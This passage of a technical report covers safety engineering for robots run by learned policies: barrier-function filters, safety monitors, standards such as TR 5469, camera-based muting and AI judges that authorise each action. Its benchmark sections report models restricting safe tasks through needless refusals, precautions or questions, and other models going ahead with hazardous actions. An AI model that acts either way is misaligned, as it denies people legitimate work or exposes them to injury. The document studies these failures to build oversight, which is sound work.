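2. **Software filter.** An ordinary program compares the proposal with its own limit of 230 and slows the movement to that speed.
3. **Drive.** The robot controller converts the result into joint targets, and the drives produce the torque to follow them.
4. **Safety monitor.** A safety-rated controller calculates the gripper's actual speed from the joint sensors and compares it with 250. It uses neither the policy's proposal nor the filter's result.
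5. **Stop.** If the gripper exceeds 250, the monitor makes the drives brake and then removes their torque.

A normal cycle ends at step 4. If the filter crashes and passes on the original target, the arm speeds up until the monitor stops it. The filter prevents most of these stops, but only the monitor counts towards the performance level.

A fixed speed limit is easy to check, but one that depends on the distance to a moving person is harder, because a command that is acceptable now may leave too little room to brake a moment later.

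### The control-barrier condition

A *control barrier function* measures how much safety margin a robot has left. The filter accepts a command only if it meets this condition:

ḣ(x,u) ≥ −α(h(x))

- **x** is the state of the system, such as the robot's position and speed.
- **u** is the command, such as an acceleration.
- **h(x)** is the margin. It is positive in the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside.
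- **ḣ(x,u)** is the rate at which the margin changes if the robot carries out the command. A negative value means the margin is shrinking.
- **α** is a function that is zero when the margin is zero and grows with the margin. A common choice is α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant.

The condition lets a robot with plenty of margin use it up quickly. At the edge of the safe region, the right-hand side is zero, so the margin must not shrink. In the mathematical model, a robot that starts in the safe region and always meets the condition never leaves it.

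To disturb the policy as little as possible, a typical filter sends the command closest to the policy's proposal that meets the condition:

minimise (u − u_policy)², subject to ḣ(x,u) ≥ −α(h(x))

### A braking example

Take a gripper that approaches a wall at speed v, with a gap d between them. The command u is the gripper's acceleration towards the wall. It can brake at a = 2.5 metres per second squared and must always stop at least C = 0.25 metres away. Its braking distance is v²/(2a), so the margin is

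h = d − C − v²/(2a)

The gap shrinks at speed v, and the speed changes at rate u. The margin therefore changes at

ḣ = −v − vu/a

Putting this into the condition with α(h) = γh and solving for u gives

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

The table shows the result for a gripper moving at 1 metre per second with γ = 2 per second.

| Gap to the wall | Margin h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 m | 0.80 m | 1.5 m/s² |
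| 0.95 m | 0.50 m | 0 (it may hold its speed) |
| 0.75 m | 0.30 m | −1.0 m/s² (gentle braking) |
| 0.45 m | 0 | −2.5 m/s² (full braking) |

If the policy commands 2 metres per second squared at a gap of 1.25 metres, the filter sends 1.5. If the policy commands 1, the filter passes it unchanged. A larger γ lets the gripper brake later.

The calculation depends on the braking figure. If a heavy load reduces braking to 2 metres per second squared, a gripper that starts braking at 0.45 metres stops 0.20 metres from the wall. That is 5 centimetres too close, even though the filter calculated correctly.

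### A filter based on ISO 10218

A filter that protects people also has to predict where they will move. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) presents such a filter, built around *speed and separation monitoring*. In this method, the robot slows as a person approaches so that it can always stop before contact. ISO 10218 permits the method for shared workspaces.

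The conventional version assumes that the person keeps walking towards the robot at a constant speed until the robot has stopped. The highest permitted robot speed is then

v_max = √(v_h² + (aT)² + 2a(d − C)) − aT − v_h

where v_h is the person's speed and T the robot's reaction time. With the study's values (v_h = 1.6 metres per second, T = 0.15 seconds, a = 2.5 metres per second squared and C = 0.25 metres), the arm may move at 1.41 metres per second when the person is 2 metres away and at 0.56 when the person is 1 metre away. At 0.49 metres it has to stand still.

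Parma and colleagues replaced the constant speed with a prediction that includes the person's acceleration. A camera tracks 18 points on the body. For each pair of points, one on the person and one on the robot, the software predicts what the distance between them would be if the robot kept moving for its reaction time and then braked. The margin h is the smallest distance during that predicted stop, minus C. The software repeats the calculation 500 times a second.

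They tested two controllers based on this margin. The first is a filter that follows the planned movement as closely as it can but may leave the path to avoid a person. The second can also slow down along the path, and it limits how far each joint may stray from it. For comparison, they applied the conventional speed limit to an arm that couldn't leave its path. All three repeated the same pick-and-place task with the same recorded human movements for 15,000 simulated seconds.

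| Result | Conventional limit | Filter that may leave the path | Controller that stays near the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laps completed | 41 | 994 | 789 |
| Average time per lap | 366 s | 15 s | 19 s |
| Waypoints reached | 100% | 62.91% | 92.91% |
| Average fraction of planned speed | 0.15 | not applicable | 0.81 |

The filter was fastest but missed more than a third of its waypoints, and its detours took the arm into the operator's space. The controller that stays near the path reduced the average position error from 38 to 14 millimetres, and from 23 to 11 millimetres on a real UR10e, a large arm from Universal Robots. It still missed about 7 per cent of its waypoints in simulation, which could leave boxes behind in a packing cell.

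If the conventional limit always assumed a person walking towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, part of these gains comes from measuring the person's actual movement, which a conventional limit could also use. The listed limit on how far a joint may stray is 4.43 radians (254 degrees) for the first two joints and more for the others. A limit that wide would hardly restrict the arm, so either the figure is wrong or the accuracy comes from the controller's penalties for position errors.

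The arm followed stored movements, not a learned policy. The same filter could process a policy's commands, but a policy might produce more unusual movements, which would be a harder test of the filter.

### Why the proof does not give the code a performance level

When Parma and colleagues tested their framework with a live person, the margin fell below zero several times, although they write that the framework "mathematically guarantees safety". Sometimes the arm was already backing away, but at other times it was still moving towards the person, which they call a potentially hazardous state. It couldn't reverse at once because its joints have limited acceleration.

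The proof requires that a command meeting the condition is always available. When someone lunges at the arm, there may be no such command within the motors' limits, and the controller then brakes as hard as it can. A larger C would leave more margin for unexpected events but would also slow the work.

A performance level also needs evidence about the equipment that carries out the calculation:

- **Sensors.** The equations take the person's position as given. If the camera misses a hand behind a box, the software calculates a comfortable margin for the wrong scene.
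- **Hardware.** The software ran on a desktop processor. Nobody has established a PFHD for that computer as part of a safety function.
- **Software.** The controller uses Python and ROS 2 on Ubuntu Linux. A correct formula doesn't show that the program implements it correctly, or that its developers followed the process the safety standards require.
- **Timing.** The software failed to find a solution within its 2-millisecond cycle in 0.0004 per cent of cycles, or about seven times an hour. It then repeated the previous command.

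One repeated command matters little, because an arm moving at 1 metre per second travels only 2 millimetres per cycle. But 100 failures in a row would move it 20 centimetres with no new calculation. The published percentage doesn't show whether the failures were isolated or consecutive.

The mathematics can still help with certification, because checking the margin is much easier than finding the best command. In the braking example, a safety-rated controller can check that h is above zero using only the gap, the speed and some simple arithmetic. A builder could leave the optimiser unrated and put this check, with rated sensors, in the safety path.

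### Changing a command or stopping the robot

A filter keeps the robot working, but a monitor that only stops the robot is easier to verify because engineers can test that one reaction at the worst speed and load. A filter can produce many movements that neither the policy nor a programmer chose, and any of them might hit a shelf. An error in the filter's calculations could also turn a harmless proposal into a harmful command.

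A filter can also disrupt the policy. If it holds the gripper 20 centimetres short of a box, the policy may keep outputting the same movement indefinitely. The filter may also divert the arm into a position that never appeared in the training data, where the policy's next output is worse.

A monitor has the opposite problem of stopping too often. ISO and IEC discuss both designs in their technical report TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). According to the report, simple limits on an AI component's output can be so restrictive that the system behaves like the limiter, which removes the reason for using AI. If a machine can't stop instantly, a monitor also has to react while the machine can still reach a safe state. The report suggests using barrier functions to signal when to switch to a conventional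 controller.

Using both a filter and a monitor is usually best for a fixed arm, with a gap between their limits like the one between 230 and 250 millimetres per second above. If the limits were the same, a tiny overshoot would stop production. The builder should also record how often the filter intervenes. A sudden increase may warn the builder, before the monitor has to act, that the policy or its surroundings have changed.

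Adding a human supervisor isn't always an improvement. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who takes over from a cautious self-driving car without realising there is black ice on the road.

### When the safety function itself uses learning

Some safety functions need information that simple sensors can't provide. A laser scanner can detect that something is in an aisle, but it usually can't distinguish a pallet from a crouching person. A trained vision model may be able to tell them apart, but if the safety function relies on that model, a recognition error can directly remove someone's protection.

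The established standards offer little guidance on AI. In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety* (2022), KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reported that IEC 61508 contained no usable information on AI and that the revision then under way wasn't due to include any. ISO and IEC published TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence. Functional safety and AI systems*, on 8 January 2024, according to its catalogue entry. It is a technical report, so it has no binding requirements.

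TR 5469 sorts AI by its role in the safety system. The robot examples in the table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system and able to make its decisions automatically | A vision model detects a person and triggers a stop |
| A2 | Part of the safety system but unable to make its decisions | A model helps diagnose a worn sensor |
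| B1, B2 | Used only to develop the safety system; B1 if the resulting function can make automatic decisions, B2 if not | A model helps engineers design a stop function |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A policy's erratic movements trigger more stops |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it, because of separation and control | A policy runs behind fully independent limits |

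A builder who keeps a policy outside the safety path will usually aim for level D. But one of TR 5469's examples of level C is a change in how often the safety system has to act, so a policy that constantly runs into its limits may not qualify for D. The extra stops also wear out any contactors faster, which raises their failure rate.

TR 5469 also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II needs additional methods to fill the gaps, and no sufficient methods were known for Class III when the report appeared. Deep-learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III, although the ordinary software that runs them can be Class I. At level D, existing standards are enough for every class, and the AI may keep learning during operation. At levels A to C, learning has to finish before use.

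Developers of a Class II person detector have to choose the properties it needs, the methods for achieving them and the criteria for accepting the result. They make these choices for the data, the training and the model's output. The data, for example, might need to include people who are kneeling, carrying boxes or half hidden by a rack. TR 5469 does not specify the numbers, and the certification company Nemko lists the lack of a quantitative link to SILs among the document's limitations.

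### The unfinished specification, TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning this guidance into a technical specification, TS 22440. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. The British standards body, BSI, announced Part 2 in its *New Work Item Proposal*. BSI explains that gaps in the existing safety standards make it difficult for industries to adopt AI.

Part 1 covers AI inside safety functions, AI used to design or verify them, and conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine. The last category includes the usual design for learned policies. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, developers are meant to use the document with the applicable functional-safety standards, so it won't replace ISO 13849 or ISO 10218.

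Part 3 of ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is listed as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026. In June, NVIDIA still described TS 22440 as upcoming. A manufacturer that claims to follow TS 22440 is therefore following a draft, and a buyer should ask which draft.

### The EU's rules on self-evolving systems

The EU's Machinery Regulation, as adopted in 2023, places safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" in its strictest group of products. An independent conformity assessment body has to assess them, even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant harmonised standard. The same applies to such systems built into a machine, but only the system needs this assessment, not the whole machine.

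The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A model that keeps learning in the factory clearly fits the description. It is less clear whether a vision model does if its developers trained it once and then froze it. A manufacturer could argue that its behaviour no longer evolves, but it is safer to budget for an outside assessment until the authorities settle the question.

Some rules matter even when the learned policy is outside the safety path. The control system of a self-evolving machine with some autonomy must not make it act beyond its defined task and movement space. Safety-rated position limits can enforce the movement space, but they can't detect whether the arm is doing its assigned task. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change those limits in a way that could create a hazard, even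 while the machine is learning. If the safety system is software-based, the machine must record data on safety-related decisions, and that data must remain available for a year.

### NVIDIA's outside-in safety

Robots normally detect people with sensors on their own bodies. *Outside-in safety* adds cameras mounted in the building. NVIDIA publishes an open-source design for this as part of its Halos platform, with four main components:

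- **A perception pipeline** uses AI to detect and track people and vehicles across several cameras. It reports events such as a person entering a marked area.
- **A monitor** checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those in the training data.
- **An event integrator** combines reports from different cameras. It passes on those that reach a high level of confidence and discards any that arrive late.
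- **A decision maker** runs on the computer's isolated safety processor. It can stop the robot, change its speed or temporarily switch off some of its onboard safety functions, which engineers call *muting*.

NVIDIA's main example is a forklift that loads trailers. Its onboard sensors can register the trailer walls and cargo as obstacles, so it crawls or stops. When the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the decision maker mutes the onboard safety system and the forklift works at full speed. If a worker enters the area or the camera images deteriorate, the decision maker turns the onboard safety system back on.

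NVIDIA describes the example as a "safety concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland". Inspecting a concept can show that the approach is reasonable, but it doesn't certify a particular forklift, camera layout or trained model. NVIDIA also lists TR 5469 among the standards in its laboratory's inspection of Agility's Digit. Since TR 5469 has no requirements, that part of the inspection can show only that Agility used its guidance.

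### Fewer stops, but no accepted failure rate

The case for outside cameras is strongest where a robot's own view is poor. A ceiling camera can detect a worker behind a rack before the worker steps into the robot's path, so the robot can slow down early. Fewer false alarms also save time and give staff less reason to bypass the safeguard. The Robot Report's *FORT and NVIDIA launch AI-driven Outside-In Safety blueprint* (2026) adds that companies could reuse existing cameras. These are largely the makers' own claims, and the announcement gives no measured reduction in stops or injuries.

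Vision can be part of a certified safety function. Parma and colleagues write that, since a 2022 IEC specification for vision-based protective devices, manufacturers have begun to offer certified systems that track people in real time. The certificate for such a device doesn't cover a general vision model connected to old security cameras.

The main objection is that there is no accepted method for assigning a failure rate to a learned detector. According to TR 5469, testing can produce a confidence interval for the error rate but no hard upper limit. The interval is valid only if the conditions in use resemble those in the tests.

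For PL d, the system must miss fewer than 10⁻⁶ people per hour. If workers enter the loading area five times an hour while the forklift's own protection is muted, that allows no more than one miss in 5 million entries. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 15 million entries without a miss, or some 340 years at one loading dock. At a hundred docks it would still take more than three years, and the model would have to stay the same and conditions similar throughout.

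Simulation can produce test cases much faster, and NVIDIA's design includes synthetic camera streams. But simulations may not reproduce the dirty lenses, reflective jackets or unusual postures that cause a camera system to miss a real person. More cameras help only if they don't all fail for the same reason. If they all rely on one model that has never learned to recognise a kneeling person, it may miss them from every angle. TR 5469 suggests using different training data, development teams or types of sensor to reduce these shared failures.

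Conditions also change after installation, for example when a company moves the lights, introduces new uniforms or stacks pallets higher. NVIDIA's monitor should detect some of these changes and restore the onboard protection, but it can miss others. TR 5469 warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong answer with high confidence. The monitor can classify an image as normal even when it contains a person whom the model doesn't recognise.

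A high confidence threshold in the event integrator reduces false alarms but may also hold back an uncertain sighting of a real person. Discarding late reports keeps decisions current, but a discarded report may be the only warning that someone has entered. Muting the onboard protection should therefore depend on a steady supply of fresh evidence that the area is clear, and the protection should resume whenever that evidence stops or becomes doubtful.

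Much of the risk comes from letting the cameras mute the forklift's onboard sensors. If the cameras can only slow or stop the forklift, the onboard sensors still protect anyone the cameras miss, and the learned detector can reduce risk without a performance level of its own. If the cameras can mute those sensors, the detector has to be as dependable as the protection it switches off. A company that doesn't allow muting gives up the faster trailer loading, because the forklift will still slow down when its own sensors mistake a wall for an obstacle.

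## Harmful actions that the limits allow

An action is *authorised* if its sender has the right to command it now. It is *acceptable* if it doesn't foreseeably expose anyone to a harm that the risk assessment rules out. A control platform checks authorisation and limits movement, but an authorised action within those limits can still be unacceptable.

### A tray of hot parts

Suppose an arm moves trays of metal parts from an oven to a cooling rack. Once the parts are cool, it moves them to a bench, where a worker picks them up for inspection. One day a box is blocking the rack, and the learned policy controlling the arm moves a tray straight from the oven to the usual spot on the bench. The parts are at 180 °C and look the same as cold ones.

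| Check | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Message authentication | The tag is valid and the counter is new | Pass |
| Command authority | The policy holds the current lease and the cell is in automatic mode | Pass |
| Speed | 150 mm/s, with a limit of 250 | Pass |
| Force | 20 newtons as the tray touches the bench, with a limit of 50 | Pass |
| Position | The bench is inside the permitted space | Pass |
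| Distance | The worker is 1.2 metres away, and the minimum at this speed is 0.61 | Pass |

The figures are invented, except that the minimum distance comes from the conventional separation formula with Parma and colleagues' values.

The arm withdraws and stops. Forty seconds later the worker turns round, grips the tray and gets burned. An emergency stop at that point would make no difference, because nothing is moving. The safety functions monitor the arm, but the hazard is now the hot tray on the bench.

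Suppose an engineer's laptop runs a script that reads a thermal camera above the bench. The script detects the hot tray and sends a command to move it to an empty shelf behind the fence. The move would be good, but the script holds no lease, so the controller rejects the command and the tray stays in front of the worker. The controller should still reject it, because if it accepted commands from anyone who meant well, there would be no single point of control.

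### What the robot standard already requires

An integrator could fairly reply that this cell is badly designed. ISO 10218-2 requires the integrator to assess the tools, the workpieces and the intended use as well as the arm. Burns are an ordinary machinery hazard, and an oven next to an inspection bench is an obvious source of them.

Once the integrator has identified the hazard, there are several ways to deal with it:

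- **Remove it.** The oven can hold each tray until the parts have cooled, so the arm never carries anything hot.
- **Lock the access.** The arm puts trays behind a hatch that stays locked until a sensor measures a safe temperature. A broken sensor or a cut cable keeps the hatch locked.
- **Restrict the gripper.** A safety controller lets the gripper open only over the cooling rack, unless the tray is already cool.

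The locked hatch can have a performance level. The worker reaches for a tray every few minutes and can't see that it is hot, so exposure is frequent and the worker is unlikely to avoid a burn. The decision tree in ISO 13849-1 therefore gives PL c if the worst likely burn would heal and PL e if it would do permanent damage. An infrared thermometer can read far too low on shiny metal, so the sensor needs some care, but this is normal engineering. None of this depends on how the policy chooses its actions.

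*A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) criticises current standards for a narrow, hardware-focused idea of safety. This criticism is too harsh for ISO 10218-2, because the integrator would have identified the hot tray as a hazard if they had followed that standard.

### When the tasks are open-ended

The integrator's assessment depends on knowing what the robot will handle and why, but a general-purpose policy may be told to "clear the bench" one day and "help with the packing" the next. The hatch protects the worker from hot trays, but it doesn't stop the arm from leaving a knife with its blade towards someone or a bottle of solvent beside the oven.

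*CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly such combinations multiply. The Toshiba researchers defined 41 causes of household hazards, such as wiping a stove burner that is still hot, and applied them to 181 simulated home environments by changing the properties of objects, for example from cold to hot or from clean to dirty. This produced 732,370 pairs of an action and a situation, some safe and some unsafe. In their longer tasks, an average scene contains 96 objects, which makes 4,560 possible pairs of objects, not counting differences in their positions or states.

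An integrator can group hazards by a physical quantity instead of listing every pair in the risk assessment. For example, the rule "nothing above 45 °C leaves the fenced area" covers trays, pans and soldering irons. Grouping works less well when the danger depends on the relationship between things. A metal spoon is harmless in a drawer but a fire risk in a running microwave oven, and measuring the spoon alone would not show the difference.

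The integrator can also limit the intended use to a list of tasks and objects. The standard's method then still applies, and this suits most factories, though the buyer loses some of the flexibility that made a general-purpose policy attractive. In a home, or a workshop where the jobs change daily, nobody can write a complete list in advance. Part of the assessment then has to happen while the robot is working, and the obvious way to do it is with another trained model.

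### How well models judge physical danger

Google DeepMind has developed a series of tests called ASIMOV. The first appeared in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), along with "robot constitutions", which are safety rules in ordinary language for a model to follow. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version, which includes 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos based on American hospital reports of real injuries. It also includes 164 images with stated limits for the robot, such as 10 kilograms per arm, in which models must point to the objects that the robot could safely handle.

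The best models of September 2025 identified the likely type of injury in 92.3 per cent of the written scenarios on average. They were worse at predicting how an action would change the risk, with a top score of 74 per cent. The hot tray requires this harder skill, because a model must not only know that hot metal burns but also predict that putting the tray on this bench will burn somebody. In the image test, models broke the stated limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases.

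The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, came out with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. Google DeepMind (2026) uses it to test whether a model that directs the robot's action model refuses unsafe calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, claim significant gains on two other safety tests. They also report that the model halts a humanoid when someone comes near and resumes by itself once the area is clear. These are the maker's claims. An automatic restart is acceptable only if nobody can be in the danger zone undetected. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells customers not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

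*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models. Its benchmark has 1,092 tasks based on a single image and 540 based on a sequence of frames, all from generated video. The model must choose a response, such as proceeding, refusing, asking a question or proceeding with precautions. It must also identify the risk and propose a suitable next step. The table shows the results for single images.

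| Model | Whole decision correct | Went ahead when it should have intervened | Restricted a safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 4.6% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 6.5% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3% | 64.7% | 1.9% |

The two leading models almost never agreed to a plainly harmful request. Their more common mistake was restricting safe tasks, by refusing or by adding a needless precaution or question. The small Qwen model, by contrast, went ahead in nearly two thirds of the cases that called for caution.

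The hot tray task is acceptable with the right precaution. In the frame sequences, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the wrong response to 30.9 per cent of tasks of this kind. When its choice was right, it misidentified the risk 7.1 per cent of the time, and when both were right, its proposed handling failed 20.2 per cent of the time. It therefore got all three right in about 51 per cent of these tasks (0.691 × 0.929 × 0.798). The marking was fairly lenient, since a list of precautions passed if it covered half of those in the reference answer.

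These scores are somewhat uncertain. GPT-5 marked the explanations and proposed actions, and it passed 4.5 to 5.9 per cent of the answers that human experts had failed. GPT-6 Astra helped to review the reference answers, which may have given it an advantage. Even so, the best models did much worse than human experts. When three additional experts labelled a sample, their majority choice of response matched the reference in over 90 per cent of cases, compared with about 73 per cent for the best models on the full set.

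A sequence of actions is harder to keep safe than a single one. Farag and colleagues gave models complete written descriptions of each scene, so the models didn't have to interpret images. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2 per cent of unsafe single actions. But when it had to plan whole household tasks, averaging about 22 steps and 12 potential hazards, it finished only 78 per cent of them safely, and every other model stayed below 65 per cent. A 1.1 per cent chance that each step is unsafe or fails is enough to reduce the success rate of 22-step plans to about 78 per cent.

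### How ready the models are for industry

Some gaps in a model's judgement would matter less if its developers had built safeguards around it. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) surveys the research literature for such safeguards. A *robotic foundation model* is a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks and robots. The researchers, from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, drew up 149 criteria for industrial use and applied them to 324 models that can handle objects.

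The highest-rated model, Gemini Robotics 1.5, met 12 per cent of the criteria. Only 11 of the 324 models (3.4 per cent) met at least one criterion for safety and compliance, and 4.9 per cent met at least one for real-time performance, while about three quarters met at least one for adaptability. The yearly figures show no clear shift towards safety.

GPT-5.1 made all 48,276 judgements from the papers and was told to reject any criterion that a paper didn't clearly support. On three papers that an expert also rated, it missed 22.6 per cent of the criteria that the expert considered met and wrongly credited 1.9 per cent of the others, so the scores are probably somewhat low. They also measure what developers wrote down, and a paper about a policy may not mention the safety controller in the robot's laboratory. The survey is good evidence that developers rarely document safety, but weaker evidence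 about how dangerous any particular installation is. Sárosi found a similar lag in humanoid research, where the use of key safety standards trails the technology.

### Authorising each action

A lease lets its holder send any command until the lease ends. Several developers propose checking each action just before the robot carries it out. Their proposals differ greatly in what is checked and in who or what judges it.

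*Should robot software have execution authorization separate from deployment?*, a forum post by RLSOK's developer, describes an open-source program that checks whether a ROS 2 robot's software still has permission to act. Before each command, RLSOK compares the software release, its approval, the robot's configuration and a short-lived permit with what somebody approved earlier. When the developer replaced the approved joint controller in a test with simulated hardware, the result changed from "would allow" to "would block". The test sent no motion commands, and the developer states that an "allow" is not a claim of physical safety.

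xZane checks the content of the action. Its developer, Julio, in *A runtime that sits between an LLM and physical actuation*, explains that the integrator declares what a device may do and within what bounds. Fixed code then rejects any proposed action outside them. A separate layer responds only to sensor readings, and the device's own safety functions remain underneath. Julio has run it on a mobile robot, a robot vacuum cleaner and a television.

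RoboGuard, the subject of *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), checks the order and context of actions. A trusted language model, separate from the one that makes the plan, turns general safety rules into specific ones for the current surroundings. It writes them in *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about sequences of events. For the tray, a rule might be

G (hot(tray) → ¬place(tray, bench))

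G means "at every moment", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The plan "pick up the hot tray, place it on the bench" breaks the rule. The plan "pick up the tray, place it on the rack, wait until it is cool, move it to the bench" satisfies it. A conventional program compares the plan with the rule and can look for a compliant plan close to the one proposed.

| Proposal | What is checked | Who or what judges | Would it stop the hot tray? |
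|---|---|---|---|
| RLSOK | Approval, software and configuration | Fixed code | No |
| xZane | The action's type and bounds | Fixed code, with the integrator's limits | Only if the integrator declared a limit that covers it |
| RoboGuard | The plan against rules for this scene | A language model writes the rules and fixed code applies them | Only if the model writes a suitable rule and the system recognises that the tray is hot |
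| Directing model, such as Gemini Robotics ER 2 | The whole situation | A trained model | Possibly, with no guarantee |

Proposals further down the table can cover more hazards, but their verdicts are harder to verify. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, adds that ASIMOV-Agentic tests a model's behaviour but does not determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site. A site-specific permit would do that, but one worded "may place trays on the bench" would still have allowed the robot to place the hot tray there.

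The judge should examine the proposed action, because a change in an instruction's wording, innocent or deliberate, can lead a model to take unsafe actions that can't be seen from the wording.

### Mistakes in both directions

A judge can allow a harmful action or block a harmless one. Suppose an arm places 1,000 objects in an eight-hour shift and one placement is harmful. The table applies the error rates Farag and colleagues measured for single actions.

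| Judge | Harmless placements blocked per shift | One harmful placement allowed every |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 227 | 125 shifts |
| Qwen3-32B | 66 | 12 shifts |
| GPT-4.1 | 104 | 5 shifts |

With Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, a supervisor would get an alarm about every two minutes, and only one alarm in 228 would be real. Most people would soon approve the flagged actions without looking. The judge would still allow a harmful placement once in 1,000 hours, which is ten times the highest failure rate that PL a permits. The benchmark's actions are deliberately varied and half of them are unsafe, so a judge might do much better in a familiar cell. The integrator would have to measure the judge's error rates in that cell.

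A commenter replying to Julio's post also wants the developers of every such system to publish how often it blocks completely harmless runs. The commenter's own safety check triggers on about 4 per cent of them. Without this figure, a buyer can't tell a careful judge from one that simply blocks a lot.

Blocking an action also leaves the robot partway through a task. If the judge refuses to let the arm put down a hot tray, the arm is still holding it, so every refusal needs an approved exit state. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) criticises existing runtime guards for halting the task when they intervene. It adds that they work poorly when the instruction is harmless but a hazard develops during the task, as it did with the blocked rack.

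### The cost of waiting for a verdict

*RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of a model's decision time. Eight models steered a robot through a simulated city on 36 routes with pedestrians and vehicles. The simulation paused while the model was working in one condition and kept running in the other.

Similar shares of trips reached the destination, 91.3 per cent when the simulation paused and 94.1 per cent when it kept running. But collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per trip when it kept running, and 84 per cent of the collisions in that condition happened while the model was still deciding. The instructions also differed slightly between the conditions, so timing may not explain the whole increase.

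Results were worse when the models reasoned for longer, with 62.0 collisions per trip. Anthropic's Fable took 5.8 seconds to respond at medium effort and 51.9 seconds at higher effort, but the robot's progress per decision improved only from 1.69 to 1.88 metres.

An arm behind a fence can wait more safely than a robot standing in a crowd, but waiting still slows the work. If a judge took 5.8 seconds over each of the 1,000 placements, it would take up 97 minutes of the shift. At 51.9 seconds, the checks alone would take over 14 hours. A fixed rule in a safety PLC that reacts within 40 milliseconds would add at most 40 seconds in total. A slow judge can't keep up with a policy that sends several targets a second, so it has to assess whole steps, such as "place the tray on the bench".

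The judge's approval can also go out of date. The bench may be clear when the judge looks, but a worker may arrive three seconds later. Each approval should therefore expire quickly, and a fast check should confirm the important facts just before the gripper opens.

### Who judges the judge

The main objection to per-action authorisation is that a trained judge has no performance level either, and it may make the same mistakes as the policy. In the example above, Gemini 3 Pro missed one harmful placement in 125. If half of all harmful placements came from mistakes they shared, the judge would miss one about every two shifts.

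Fixed code can act as the judge instead of a model. It can apply a narrow rule, engineers can test it completely, and it can run on hardware that the policy can't reach. But the rule also needs facts, and those may come from a model. In RoboGuard's notation, the formula for the tray is easy to verify, but somebody or something still has to establish that hot(tray) is true. If a vision model does that, the check is no more dependable than the vision model.

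An integrator can sometimes rewrite a rule so that it depends only on simple facts that rated sensors can measure. "Don't put a hot tray where a worker will reach for it" requires a prediction about the worker, while "Don't release a tray outside the fence unless it is below 45 °C" requires only the tray's temperature and position. The stricter rule blocks some harmless placements, such as a hot tray on an empty bench at night, but it can have a performance level and it works with any policy.

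Permitting only listed actions is stricter than forbidding listed hazards. A rule that forbids particular hazards gives no protection against a new one. If the rule instead permits only particular placements, a new task may be blocked, which means a delay and a call to the integrator. For a robot that can burn or crush someone, that is much less serious than a missed hazard.

A trained judge is still useful for hazards that no rule covers. It can reduce risk without a performance level as long as it can't override a rule or relax a limit, just as a camera system can if it can only slow or stop a forklift.

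Simple rules cannot prevent some hazards. If a policy controlling a robot in a canteen kitchen puts a spoon that has touched peanuts into the wrong bowl, no sensor on the robot measures the danger, and the movement is the same as for a clean spoon. The operator can have a person check such steps, use a judge that is not safety-rated and accept its errors, or leave the task to people.
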